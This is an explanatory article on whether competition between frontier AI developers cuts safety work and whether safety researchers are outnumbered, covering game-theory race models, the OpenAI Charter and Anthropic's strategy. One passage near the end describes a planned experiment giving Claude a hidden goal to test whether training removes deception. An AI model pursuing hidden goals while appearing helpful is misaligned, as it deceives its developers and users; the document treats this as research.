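# Competition between AI developers and the shortage of safety researchers

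## What the two claims say

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who worry about these companies, including some of their employees, often make two claims. One is that competition leads the companies to release systems before they have finished making them safe. The other is that far fewer people work on AI safety than on making AI more capable.

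Both claims were familiar complaints by September 2026. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026), Mills reported that industry insiders had told the news site Axios that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), written for the American broadcaster NPR, Huo described researchers who fear that the industry is racing on capability while safety measures lag. The racing claim is about what companies have reason to do, and the outnumbered claim is about how many people do each kind of work. Speakers tend to treat the two as one claim, but evidence for one may not bear on the other.

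### Capability, safety and alignment research

Capability research is meant to make AI systems do more, or do it faster or more cheaply. Safety research is meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Building a filter to block questions about making nerve agents is safety research but not alignment research, because the filter doesn't change the model's own behaviour.

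*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides safety research into four areas. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring research looks for hazards such as malicious use or hidden functions in a model. Alignment research makes the model itself less hazardous, for instance less prone to dishonesty or power-seeking. Systemic safety research deals with the setting in which people build and use the model. The paper relates these areas to a rough equation from general risk analysis, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, where the multiplication sign means only that the factors interact. Robustness lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, alignment lowers the hazard, and systemic safety can lower all three. A count of safety researchers that includes only those working on alignment therefore leaves out three of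 the four areas.

### The racing claim

A race here means competition in which the benefit of being first or ahead is large enough to tempt a developer to cut precautions. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of such races since 2013, but the argument can be made without mathematics. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains it in words, and all three worked at OpenAI when they wrote it.

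The claim about competition starts from the rewards of being ahead. The first company to offer a new kind of system can win customers who later find it costly to switch. It can also secure hardware, data and research talent before they become scarce. Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα* ("AI is galloping frighteningly fast"), a Greek article from September 2026 that relays a Reuters analysis, says each new capability can help a company justify its next funding round, infrastructure investment or stock market listing. Revenue and staff then pay for the next model, and a company at the front has more influence over how the technology develops.

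The safety cost, which some papers call the safety tax, is the time, money, staff or computing power that a developer gives up by taking precautions. Askell and colleagues include data curation, testing and research into social effects. They also include losses that don't appear in a safety budget, such as the slower journeys of a self-driving car with a speed limit, or the sales a company forgoes when it declines to build a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties. A large part of the safety cost today is compute, the computing power used to train, study or run AI models. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a developer that divides its compute between serving customers, capability research and safety research. All three use the same chips, so a larger share for safety leaves less for the rest.

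A developer that takes these precautions alone therefore falls behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published that February, gives the example of a company that risks losing market share to less cautious rivals if it delays a release for more testing. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

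Suppose two equally advanced developers each plan to spend a month testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before releasing it. If both test, they launch at the same time. If only one skips the month, it launches first and takes customers from the other. The other can see this coming, so it skips the month too. They again launch at the same time, so neither has gained an advantage and both have released an untested model.

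Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party expects to do better by not cooperating. They add that such problems can be good for the public. Customers gain from a price war, for example. A race to cut safety is more like pollution, because people outside the industry bear some of the damage.

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a summary of a 2026 model, explains that firms may each prefer a slower and safer race and still find it hard to slow down alone. The argument therefore does not require reckless executives. Askell and colleagues assume that companies are motivated only by profit in order to study a bad case, but say they do not find this assumption plausible. They also warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can be self-fulfilling.

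The conclusion is that each developer takes fewer precautions than it would if all of them took precautions together. This can be true even if safety spending rises every year and developers do a great deal of testing. The stronger version, that companies release systems before the necessary safety work is done, also requires a judgement about how much work was necessary.

Competition may not lead a company to trade safety for speed if being first brings little advantage. Latecomers can build on the leader's research for free, know more about the market, and face clearer rules. Askell and colleagues accept that in many industries these advantages may outweigh those of the first mover. A company also has less reason to trade safety for speed when it is far ahead. But even without a finish line, companies that compete to stay ahead year after year have the same incentive to hurry, as long as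 the gaps between them are small and nobody's lead is secure.

Other forces reward caution. Customers avoid products they know to be dangerous, courts award damages, and regulators can block a sale. Pharmaceutical companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues argue that they do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and the market make them bear much more of the cost of a failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) likewise cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, and that anyone who blames it for weaker testing or an early launch has to show that it had that effect in the particular case.

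### The outnumbered claim

On its face, the outnumbered claim is a factual claim, and researchers have tried to quantify it since about 2020. It is worrying because people conclude from it that safety research will arrive too late, but that conclusion depends on three further premises.

The most basic is that a counter can tell the two kinds of work apart. Much of the work in AI companies resists this.

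People who argue from a count also assume that headcount tracks progress. They usually count full-time equivalents (FTEs), each of which is one person's full-time work or several part-time shares that add up to it. But Hendrycks and Mazeika list headcount as only one of a safety team's resources, along with its share of compute and its budget for collecting data. A small team with plenty of chips may learn more than a large one without them. Doubling the effort also may not double the results. Gan assumes that a developer must quadruple the compute it uses for capability research to double the pace at a given level of capability, and that safety compute has diminishing returns too. If the same rule held for people, a field with a hundred times the staff would move ten times as fast. These are assumptions in a model of compute, not measurements of researchers, but they show how far a ratio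 of people can differ from a ratio of progress.

The remaining premise is that safety must keep pace with capability. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) makes this explicit by treating the risk of disaster as dependent on how far the most advanced systems have moved beyond what safety research can handle. On this view, safety research can advance every year and still fall further behind. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relied on the same idea in September 2026 when he called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing capability so that safety research and institutions have time to catch up.

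In Gan's account, safety knowledge accumulates and what researchers learn today keeps protecting later, stronger models, so a small field could succeed given enough time. Greater capability may also help. Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that a more intelligent model could avoid failures more easily, though it could also do deliberate harm more easily. AI may not need as many safety researchers as capability researchers, just as a city needs fewer building inspectors than builders. The number needed depends on how hard the safety problems are, which can't be determined by counting researchers.

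### How the claims connect and how they come apart

The two claims are linked through company budgets. Askell and colleagues reason that a company will not invest more in responsible development once the same money would bring a better return elsewhere. A race raises the return on speed, so companies put additional chips and hires into capability. If the racing claim is true, it probably explains part of the imbalance in staff.

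The shortage of safety researchers could plausibly add to competitive pressure, too. Research can make safety features cheaper, and Hendrycks and Mazeika expect developers to adopt more of them when they cost less. When few people do that research, safety features stay expensive, and a company that adopts them falls further behind its rivals.

A company without competitors could still neglect safety. Many of the people an AI system might harm are neither its customers nor its owners, and a company has little financial reason to prevent damage it will not pay for. A large enough disaster would cause more damage than the company could pay for. Customers often cannot judge how safe a system is, and the company may not know either, so an overconfident developer can spend too little on safety even without rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists harm to third parties and competitive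 pressure as separate problems. Gan also separates the race to be first from the problem that a company bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

Companies with large safety staffs could also race each other. A developer might employ hundreds of safety researchers and still time its launch to a rival's announcement, if those researchers had no power to delay it. Safety research could also be a small field for reasons unrelated to any race, such as a lack of grants or of people with the right training. The two problems therefore have different remedies. An agreement between companies to slow down would give existing safety researchers more time but would not train new ones, and hiring more researchers would not change the reward for launching first.

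### Work that is both

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of work that fits both definitions. Engineers start with a language model trained to predict text and have it produce several answers to the same question. People say which answers they prefer, and the engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

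Training a model on human ratings looks like alignment research, because its aim is to get the model to do what people want. Raters can mark down an answer that lies or that helps a user hurt somebody. But they also prefer answers that are correct, clear and useful, so the same training can make the model a better summariser and programmer, and therefore a better product. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such side effects capabilities externalities, and note that "users prefer smarter models". *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialised feedback, aims to improve reward models for the sake of safety, but concedes that the improvement might also contribute to capability.

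People in the field still disagree about whether early work on RLHF did more good than harm. Defenders say that more ambitious alignment methods need the same tools, that researchers learn more from a working system than from a proposal, and that somebody would have developed the technique anyway. Critics answer that the work made chatbots easier to sell and drew money into the race between AI developers. The dispute depends largely on what would have happened without that work.

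Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a test that does not depend on anyone's motives. A researcher measures how much a method improves a safety goal, such as resistance to attack, and whether it also raises general ability, such as accuracy at recognising images. A method that improves the safety goal without raising general ability has shifted the balance towards safety, while one that raises both may only have produced a more capable model, with mixed effects. They advise against framing the two kinds of research as "safety vs. capabilities".

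Labelling work as safety research is a poor substitute for such a test. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes how work can pass for safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher released it, and how grant applicants have reason to describe capability work as safety work. It recommends that designers of new safety tests report how closely the scores follow general capability. If scores rise whenever models become more capable, a higher score is weak evidence of separate progress on safety.

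Safety researchers are hard to count because the total depends on the criterion used. Given twenty engineers who work on RLHF, someone who classifies them by purpose may count all twenty as safety researchers, someone who classifies them by effect may count only some, and someone who classifies them by team name may follow the company's organisation chart. The definitions above use purpose, which a counter can at least ask about, though people have reasons to describe their purposes favourably.

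### What would count as evidence

The racing claim would gain support if a developer shortened its testing because a rival was about to launch, or took more precautions once its rivals had to take them too. Safety frameworks and system cards can help provide this evidence. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. A system card is published with a model and describes how the developer tested it and the results. A framework that allows weaker precautions when a competitor moves ahead supports the claim fairly directly. A thin system card alone does not, because a company may test too little for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

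Costly delays are evidence against the claim that competition makes developers less careful, especially when a company holds back a finished model while a close competitor is selling one. Signs that customers pay more for careful developers, or that companies under little competitive pressure are no more careful than the rest, would also count against it. Executives' statements about the pressure they face are weaker evidence for either side. Executives know things outsiders don't, but they can also use competition as an excuse, and calling for common rules can benefit a company that is already ahead.

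A fair test of the claim that safety researchers are outnumbered would require counting both workforces by the same rule, in full-time equivalents, and stating how overlapping work was counted. Comparing only alignment specialists with every engineer in the industry will produce a huge gap regardless of the true ratio. If a careful count showed that the two groups were close in size, the claim would be false. The worry behind it is harder to test. It would gain support if known safety problems stayed unsolved while models grew more capable, and if more researchers, given adequate compute, solved them faster. It would be weakened if small teams kept finding workable protections in time, or if extra staff made little difference because the real shortage was compute or the authority to delay a launch.

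## 2013 to 2023: Models of a race that cuts safety

In the earlier example, two developers who both skipped a month of testing gained nothing on each other. The example doesn't show how many precautions a developer would drop if it were well ahead, or if it didn't much mind losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) answered both questions with a small mathematical model. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, published the paper as a technical report, and a journal version followed in *AI and Society* in 2016. Later modellers mostly extended the model or changed its assumptions.

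Armstrong and colleagues use a game-theory model to find the level of safety at which a race settles into a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They suggest that real teams could get there step by step. One team trims its precautions slightly, the others respond, and this continues until no team gains from another cut.

### Capability, safety and enmity

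Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A weaker team can therefore beat a stronger one by skipping more precautions.

The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, its system has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions do not affect the outcome, because only the winner's system is used.

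A successful system is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues exclude values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

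The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters. When μ is large, differences in skill usually outweigh anything a team could gain by skipping precautions. When μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally skilled and the winner depends on how many precautions each team skips, so in equilibrium the teams take hardly any.

### Two teams that know each other's capabilities

The simplest case to work through has two teams that both know who is ahead and by how much. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the payoffs in full, and the result follows from them in a few lines.

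Call the difference in capability the lead, and suppose the leader has chosen a safety level S. To overtake it, the second team must set its own safety just below S − lead. It would then win, and its payoff would be its own chance of avoiding disaster, or about S − lead. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e) × S, the chance that the leader's system is safe multiplied by what a rival's success is worth. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as

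(1 − e) × S ≥ S − lead

which simplifies to

S ≤ lead / e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race. In both papers, it therefore sets its safety to the smaller of 1 and lead / e.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e = 0.5, its safety is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.2, which would give it a payoff of 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth the same (half of 0.4), so the second team gains nothing by cutting safety to win. With e = 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Complete safety requires a lead at least as large as e.

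Strictly, lead / e is the most safety that the race permits. If the second team took no precautions, it would hold the leader to a safety level equal to the lead, and neither team could then gain by changing only its own safety level. But for any e below 1, the second team would regret winning without precautions, so lead / e is the more natural solution.

In this model, the second team never releases anything, but the danger still depends on how close behind it is, because the leader drops precautions to stay ahead.

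### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk of disaster over all the capabilities that chance might hand out, under three assumptions about what the teams know. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these risks:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
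| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row, but for different reasons. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, which shrinks on average as teams are added. The average lead is μ / (n + 1) for n teams, or 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. When no team knows any capabilities, even its own, each has a one-in-n chance of winning. Cutting safety slightly raises that chance by the same amount however many rivals there are, but the added danger matters to a team only if it wins, which is less likely with more teams.

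The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first out of five than out of two. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7 per cent for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information adds to the danger. The race is safest when teams don't know even their own capability. The researchers think this is close to the real situation in AI, since nobody knows how hard the problem is. With private information, a team knows only its own capability and cuts safety when that capability is low, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. With public information, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close, which is more common when skill matters a lot. Public information can still be safer than private information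 when both enmity and μ are low.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) were more hopeful about openness in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They modelled states racing to adopt a dangerous military technology and found that learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities lowered the risk, except in fierce races where cutting corners on safety almost guarantees victory. The 2013 model describes that kind of race, since the highest score always wins, which may be why information does so much harm in it.

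Armstrong and colleagues use the model to suggest that teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, all of which reduce either the number of competitors or the enmity between them. They also suggest that funders favour technical approaches in which skipping precautions saves little time. Secrecy might help in some cases, but it also makes trust harder to build.

### A race with many rounds

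In the 2013 model, the race lasts one round and each team chooses once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) spreads the race over many rounds of development. In each round, the players share a modest benefit from products they can already sell. The first to finish the last round wins a much larger prize.

A Safe player pays for precautions in every round and moves at a speed of 1. An Unsafe player skips them and moves at a speed s, which is greater than 1. If somebody finds out, the Unsafe player earns nothing for that round. It may also suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings, with a probability that grows with the share of rounds in which it skipped precautions. Some players are always Safe, some are always Unsafe, and conditional players begin Safe and then copy their opponent's previous move.

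Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to calculate which behaviour prevails in the long run. Members of a population (100 in the simulations) meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than working out the best strategy.

In a short race the final prize is so large that the earnings from single rounds hardly matter. Two Safe players split the prize. Two Unsafe players also split it and finish s times sooner, but each keeps its share only if it avoids a setback. The Safe pair therefore does better per round when

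risk of a setback > 1 − 1/s

This condition only establishes what is best for the players as a group. When a Safe player meets an Unsafe one, the Unsafe player takes the whole prize, so carelessness can spread even where everyone would be better off careful. Comparing what each type earns against both kinds of opponent, Han and colleagues find that Safe play spreads only when

risk of a setback > 1 − 1/(3s)

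If skipping precautions makes a player one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, carelessness is so dangerous that players avoid it without being told to. Below 0.33, players gain more from speed than they lose from setbacks, so a rule forcing them to be careful would leave them worse off. Between the thresholds, they would all do better by being careful, but they copy the careless winners. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and find that, in a short race, safety regulation raises welfare only there.

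Being found out has little effect in a short race, because the player loses only one round's earnings and can still win the prize. The result is the same even if an exposed player loses the earnings of all later rounds. Han and colleagues conclude that policy for a short race has to control the speed of development. Adding competitors widens the dilemma zone until there is no range in which players are careful by choice, because a larger group is more likely to contain an Unsafe player who wins.

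In a long race, the final prize is so distant that each round's earnings matter more, and being caught cutting safety becomes a serious penalty. Safe and conditional players then dominate. When risk is low, they can be so careful that they leave themselves worse off, and Han and colleagues suggest that a regulator should encourage risk-taking in that case. Strict monitoring would remove the conflict between private and collective interest, but it would also reduce the players' earnings.

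That advice rests on a measure of social welfare, the players' average payoff, that excludes damage to people outside the race. Even when Han and colleagues let a disaster spread, they divide the losses among the competitors. If outsiders bear much of the harm, regulation could be worthwhile at levels of risk where, in the model, it only slows innovation. Han and colleagues also list possibilities the model omits, such as that the discovery of unsafe behaviour might make the race longer, or that a very general AI system might need the combined results of several races that run on different time scales. The players are simulated, and experiments with human players came later.

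### When some competitors have more rivals than others

In the basic version of Han's model, any player can meet any other. Real companies compete in different numbers of markets. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), from the same research group, tests whether this matters by putting the players on networks. A grid, where every player has four neighbours, changed almost nothing, but scale-free networks, where a few players have very many connections and most have few, made a large difference.

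On these uneven networks, Unsafe play became less common in short races. Regulation was still needed, but under a narrower range of conditions. In long races, players took more of the risks that benefited the group, but occasionally also took risks that did not.

Much of the change came from the hubs, the players with the most connections. Hubs run more races, so they can earn more in total, and their neighbours copy them. In a short race, the hubs tended to be cautious. When the researchers divided each player's earnings by its number of rivals, the hubs lost this advantage and the results were similar to those on the grid.

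The researchers then forced some of the best-connected players to always be Safe. In a short race, converting a small minority of them made many of the other players Safe too. In a long race, converting only the player at the largest hub, 0.1 per cent of the population, was usually enough to make everyone Safe, even when the group would have gained from more risk.

The paper is better evidence that the pattern of competition matters than that a few careful companies could lead the real industry. Its simulated populations had between 100 and about 1,000 members, while only a small number of companies train frontier models. The result may therefore not justify supervising only the most influential companies.

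### Why cheaper compute need not buy safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examined whether cheaper chips would make safety work easier to afford. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, so a small lead helps but does not guarantee a win.

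Three numbers govern the result. The first two, α and β, describe how quickly safety and performance improve as a developer spends more compute on each. The third, θ, describes how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. The model's measure of safety is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, and these odds are proportional to

(safety compute)^α / (performance)^θ

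while performance is proportional to (performance compute)^β.

Suppose a fall in prices lets a developer double its compute for both safety and performance. The extra safety work multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 2^α, but the extra performance divides them by 2^(θβ). If θβ is greater than α, the system becomes more dangerous even though the developer has doubled its safety compute. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition applies when two identical developers compete. More expensive compute makes the race safer, and cheaper compute makes it less safe, exactly when θβ is greater than α.

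If α and β are both 0.5, as in one of their examples, the threshold is 1. Doubling all the compute then cuts the odds of avoiding disaster by about 16 per cent if θ is 1.5, but improves them by about 19 per cent if θ is 0.5. Nobody knows which value of θ describes real AI systems. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that some measures of safety improve steadily with compute, but note that researchers have studied this far less than the growth of performance.

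Subsidies for a single developer also have mixed effects. If developers lose something in a disaster, a large enough subsidy makes the race as safe as desired, because the recipient no longer has to worry about its rivals and can spend freely on safety. A smaller subsidy can make the race less safe. The result for large subsidies also assumes that developers value performance only as a way of winning. If they value having powerful systems sooner in itself, the recipient might spend the money on speed.

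Subsidising the more careful company is not always the safest policy. When only the winner can cause a disaster and two developers disagree sharply about how hard safety is to achieve, it is safer to help the one that thinks safety is harder. When they disagree only mildly, helping that developer can increase the risk. In some cases it is safer to help the developer that worries less about the harm a disaster would do, because a comfortable lead lets it take more precautions, while its more cautious rival cuts few of its own to keep up.

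Jensen and colleagues based these findings on calculations rather than proofs. They computed the equilibrium for many combinations of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held every time. They describe the results as robust observations about the model's behaviour. The developers in their model also cannot enter or leave the race, which matters if a subsidy would drive a competitor out of business.

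### Sharing the prize

The 2013 model has a single winner, but customers often buy from several AI companies at once. Much of the danger in the model comes from enmity (e), which is high when the losers get little. If the runner-up also earns a reasonable amount, e is lower and the leader can take more safety precautions.

Bova and colleagues explored a way to lower enmity, the "windfall clause" that O'Keefe and others proposed in 2020. Under such a clause, AI companies promise to give a large part of any enormous profits to good causes. The winner then has less to gain over the losers, provided the companies place some value on those causes.

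With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety was 0.4. If the companies regard the donations as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, slightly better than a rival's success, the formula of Bova and colleagues implies that a pledge of about 71 per cent of the profits would be enough to raise the leader's safety to 1. The leader would give away most of its winnings, but its expected payoff would rise from 0.40 to about 0.71 because it would no longer run a 60 per cent risk of getting nothing.

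In this version, every competitor has to sign before the clause takes effect. The companies must also believe that a winner will pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall this large might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is also open to doubt, because a company or state that comes second may still release its system. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between great powers, finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Jensen and colleagues ran their model once with risk only from the winner and once with a separate risk from every developer, and the best choice of whom to subsidise sometimes changed.

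### When safety does not slow a developer

The 2013 model makes the strong assumption that a team loses one unit of its score for every unit of safety it adds. This doesn't fit the training on human ratings that made chatbots both safer and more useful, or products that nobody will buy unless they are safe. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. They let θ be zero or negative to represent cases in which better performance doesn't make safety harder, and in those cases cheaper compute does improve safety.

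An engineer may make a car both safer and better at driving, but the company still has to decide whether to enable self-driving only on motorways or also on city streets. City driving makes the product more useful and more dangerous. Even if safety research does not put a company at a disadvantage in the race, the company can still face a hard choice about when to release the system and for which uses.

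A race can lead developers to cut safety work even when that work improves performance. Askell and colleagues assume only that safety work adds less to a developer's speed than something else the developer could do with the same money. This is more believable than assuming that every gain in safety brings an equal loss in performance, and it is enough to tempt a company that values speed to spend less on safety.

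The 2013 model is also hard to apply to real companies. It measures capability and safety in the same units, and nobody knows how to determine whether one company leads another by 0.2, or what its enmity is. The formula gives reason to expect fewer precautions as a lead narrows or losing becomes more painful, but it can't be used to calculate the actual probability of a disaster.

### How customers, courts and regulators reward safety

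The simplest race models leave out most of what normally makes companies careful. Askell and colleagues start from a standard result in the economics of product safety. If a company and its customers both know exactly how dangerous a product is, and the company bears the full cost of any harm, it will invest as much in safety as society would want. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years also has a reputation to protect.

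Liability and regulation can help where customers' caution is not enough, as when a car's faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver. In terms of the 2013 model, these pressures would reduce the value of winning carelessly, because a company that expects to lose customers or pay damages after a careless launch gains less by overtaking its rival.

Askell and colleagues think the incentives for safety exist in AI but are probably weaker than in older industries. Customers cannot inspect a complicated AI model, just as airline passengers cannot inspect an aircraft's software. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor method if a failure might be catastrophic. Some harms also fall on people other than the customer, such as defendants when a court uses biased software to decide who waits for trial in jail. Regulators often lack the technical knowledge they need, and a company that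 dislikes one country's rules may be able to move to another.

Sudden progress would weaken the incentives further. A company whose new system put it years ahead might gain so much power or money that customers' opinions would hardly affect it, and courts might act too late. Askell and colleagues suggest that oversight before release would then be more useful than penalties afterwards. Markets can reward safety, but they do it best when failures are visible, fairly small and easy to trace to a company, and the failures that most worry people about frontier AI are not of this kind.

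### Cooperation between developers

A company can also be careful because it expects its rivals to be careful. To study this, Askell and colleagues use a game in which two companies each decide whether to develop responsibly. If p is the first company's estimate of the chance that the second will do so, it should be responsible when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

The company's payoff is *a* if both companies are responsible, *b* if only it is, *c* if only the other company is, and *d* if neither is.

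Some invented numbers show how the market could change the outcome. Let a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1. Being responsible is worth 3p and being careless is worth 3p + 1, so the company should be careless however much it trusts its rival. Suppose instead that customers abandon a careless company whenever a responsible one is available, which reduces c to 2. Being careless is then worth p + 1, so the decision depends on trust, and the company should be responsible if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

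Askell and colleagues derive from the formula five conditions that make companies more likely to act responsibly: they trust each other, mutual caution brings large benefits, a company that is careful alone loses little, exploiting a careful rival brings little gain, and everyone does badly when all are careless. Companies can influence several of these. They can work together on safety research and open their development to outside oversight, which gives their rivals evidence that they are keeping their word. They can also correct exaggerated beliefs about how far their interests conflict, which would amount to lowering e in the 2013 model.

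They add that games played only once make cooperation look harder than it is. Companies meet repeatedly, so each can build trust early and retaliate later if another cheats. In long races with weak monitoring, Han's conditional players, who follow a version of this strategy, held off Unsafe players over a wider range of risks than unconditionally Safe players did. In short races they made no difference to the thresholds, because an Unsafe player could take the prize before retaliation did it much harm. The hope that developers will learn to cooperate is therefore strongest if AI development is a long contest with many moderate rewards, and weakest if one breakthrough decides it.

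Companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on products. Askell and colleagues point to the American nuclear power industry, whose Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and spreads good practice among their operators. Observers generally consider the institute more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. One likely reason is that the institute has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor the programme and punish companies that ignore it.

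## 2018 to 2023: Promises not to race and the release of ChatGPT

In April 2018, OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory with nothing to sell, published its Charter, a short statement of principles about artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

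In the 2013 race model, a promise not to race would work by lowering enmity. If the second team would rather help than win, the leader can keep its precautions even when its lead is small.

The promise works only if the leader believes it, though, and the Charter gave the leader little reason to, because OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and whether its chance of success had passed one half. If OpenAI was in the lead, the promise didn't help it unless other companies made the same promise. The promise also applied only to the final approach to AGI, so OpenAI could keep it and still rush every earlier product.

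In the same document, OpenAI committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it thought policy and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. Staying there took a lot of capital. When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment in July 2019, it wrote that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would mean changing its focus. It planned to license some of its technology to Microsoft instead (quoted in Willison, 2026).

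OpenAI did have a product by February 2023, when it repeated the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It also pointed to a cap on its shareholders' returns, meant to reduce the incentive to release something dangerous for profit, and said that safety progress had to increase relative to capability progress.

OpenAI came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* reports that the board approached Dario Amodei of Anthropic about merging the two companies. The board was trying to persuade Amodei to replace Altman, not applying the Charter clause, and the idea didn't get very far.

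Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, omitted the 2018 promise. He wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman did not explicitly withdraw the old promise, but in June 2026 OpenAI described the new principles as the guide to its work (OpenAI, 2026). The new wording does not oblige OpenAI to act if a careful rival is ahead, as the 2018 wording did.

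### Anthropic's case for competing

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to a July 2023 Vox report, they said they left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first from the start. OpenAI declined to comment.

Starting another AI company is an odd response to a fear of racing, since more competitors usually make the race models more dangerous. Anthropic defended the choice in an essay of March 2023, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Its main argument is that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, for four reasons:

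- Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems with nearly human abilities.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself by judging answers against written principles.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from large models.

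Vox described an experiment of this kind. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, planned to give a version of Claude, the company's chatbot, a public goal of being helpful and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether the usual training on human ratings would remove the deception. The experiment needed a model capable of keeping up a deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Vox that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked by being able to do experiments on frontier models".

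Anthropic also hoped to show that alignment research makes models more valuable to customers, which might lead rival developers to invest more in that research. Its executives later spoke of a "race to the top", in which one company's precautions push the others to match them. Anthropic's promise to pause began as a plan, announced in the essay, to commit publicly to developing models beyond certain levels of capability only if safety standards could be met.

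Anthropic acknowledged that this strategy was risky and called it a balancing act. Research done for the sake of safety might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

Critics doubted that a company dependent on investors could balance safety against competition. By July 2023 Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion, according to Vox, and a leaked presentation showed that it wanted up to $5 billion more over two years. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, Matuschak objected that it hardly discussed incentives. The founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, he wrote, and Anthropic needed to explain why they would resist it. He also wrote that the essay did not explain how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories, or why they would pay attention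 to its safety research.

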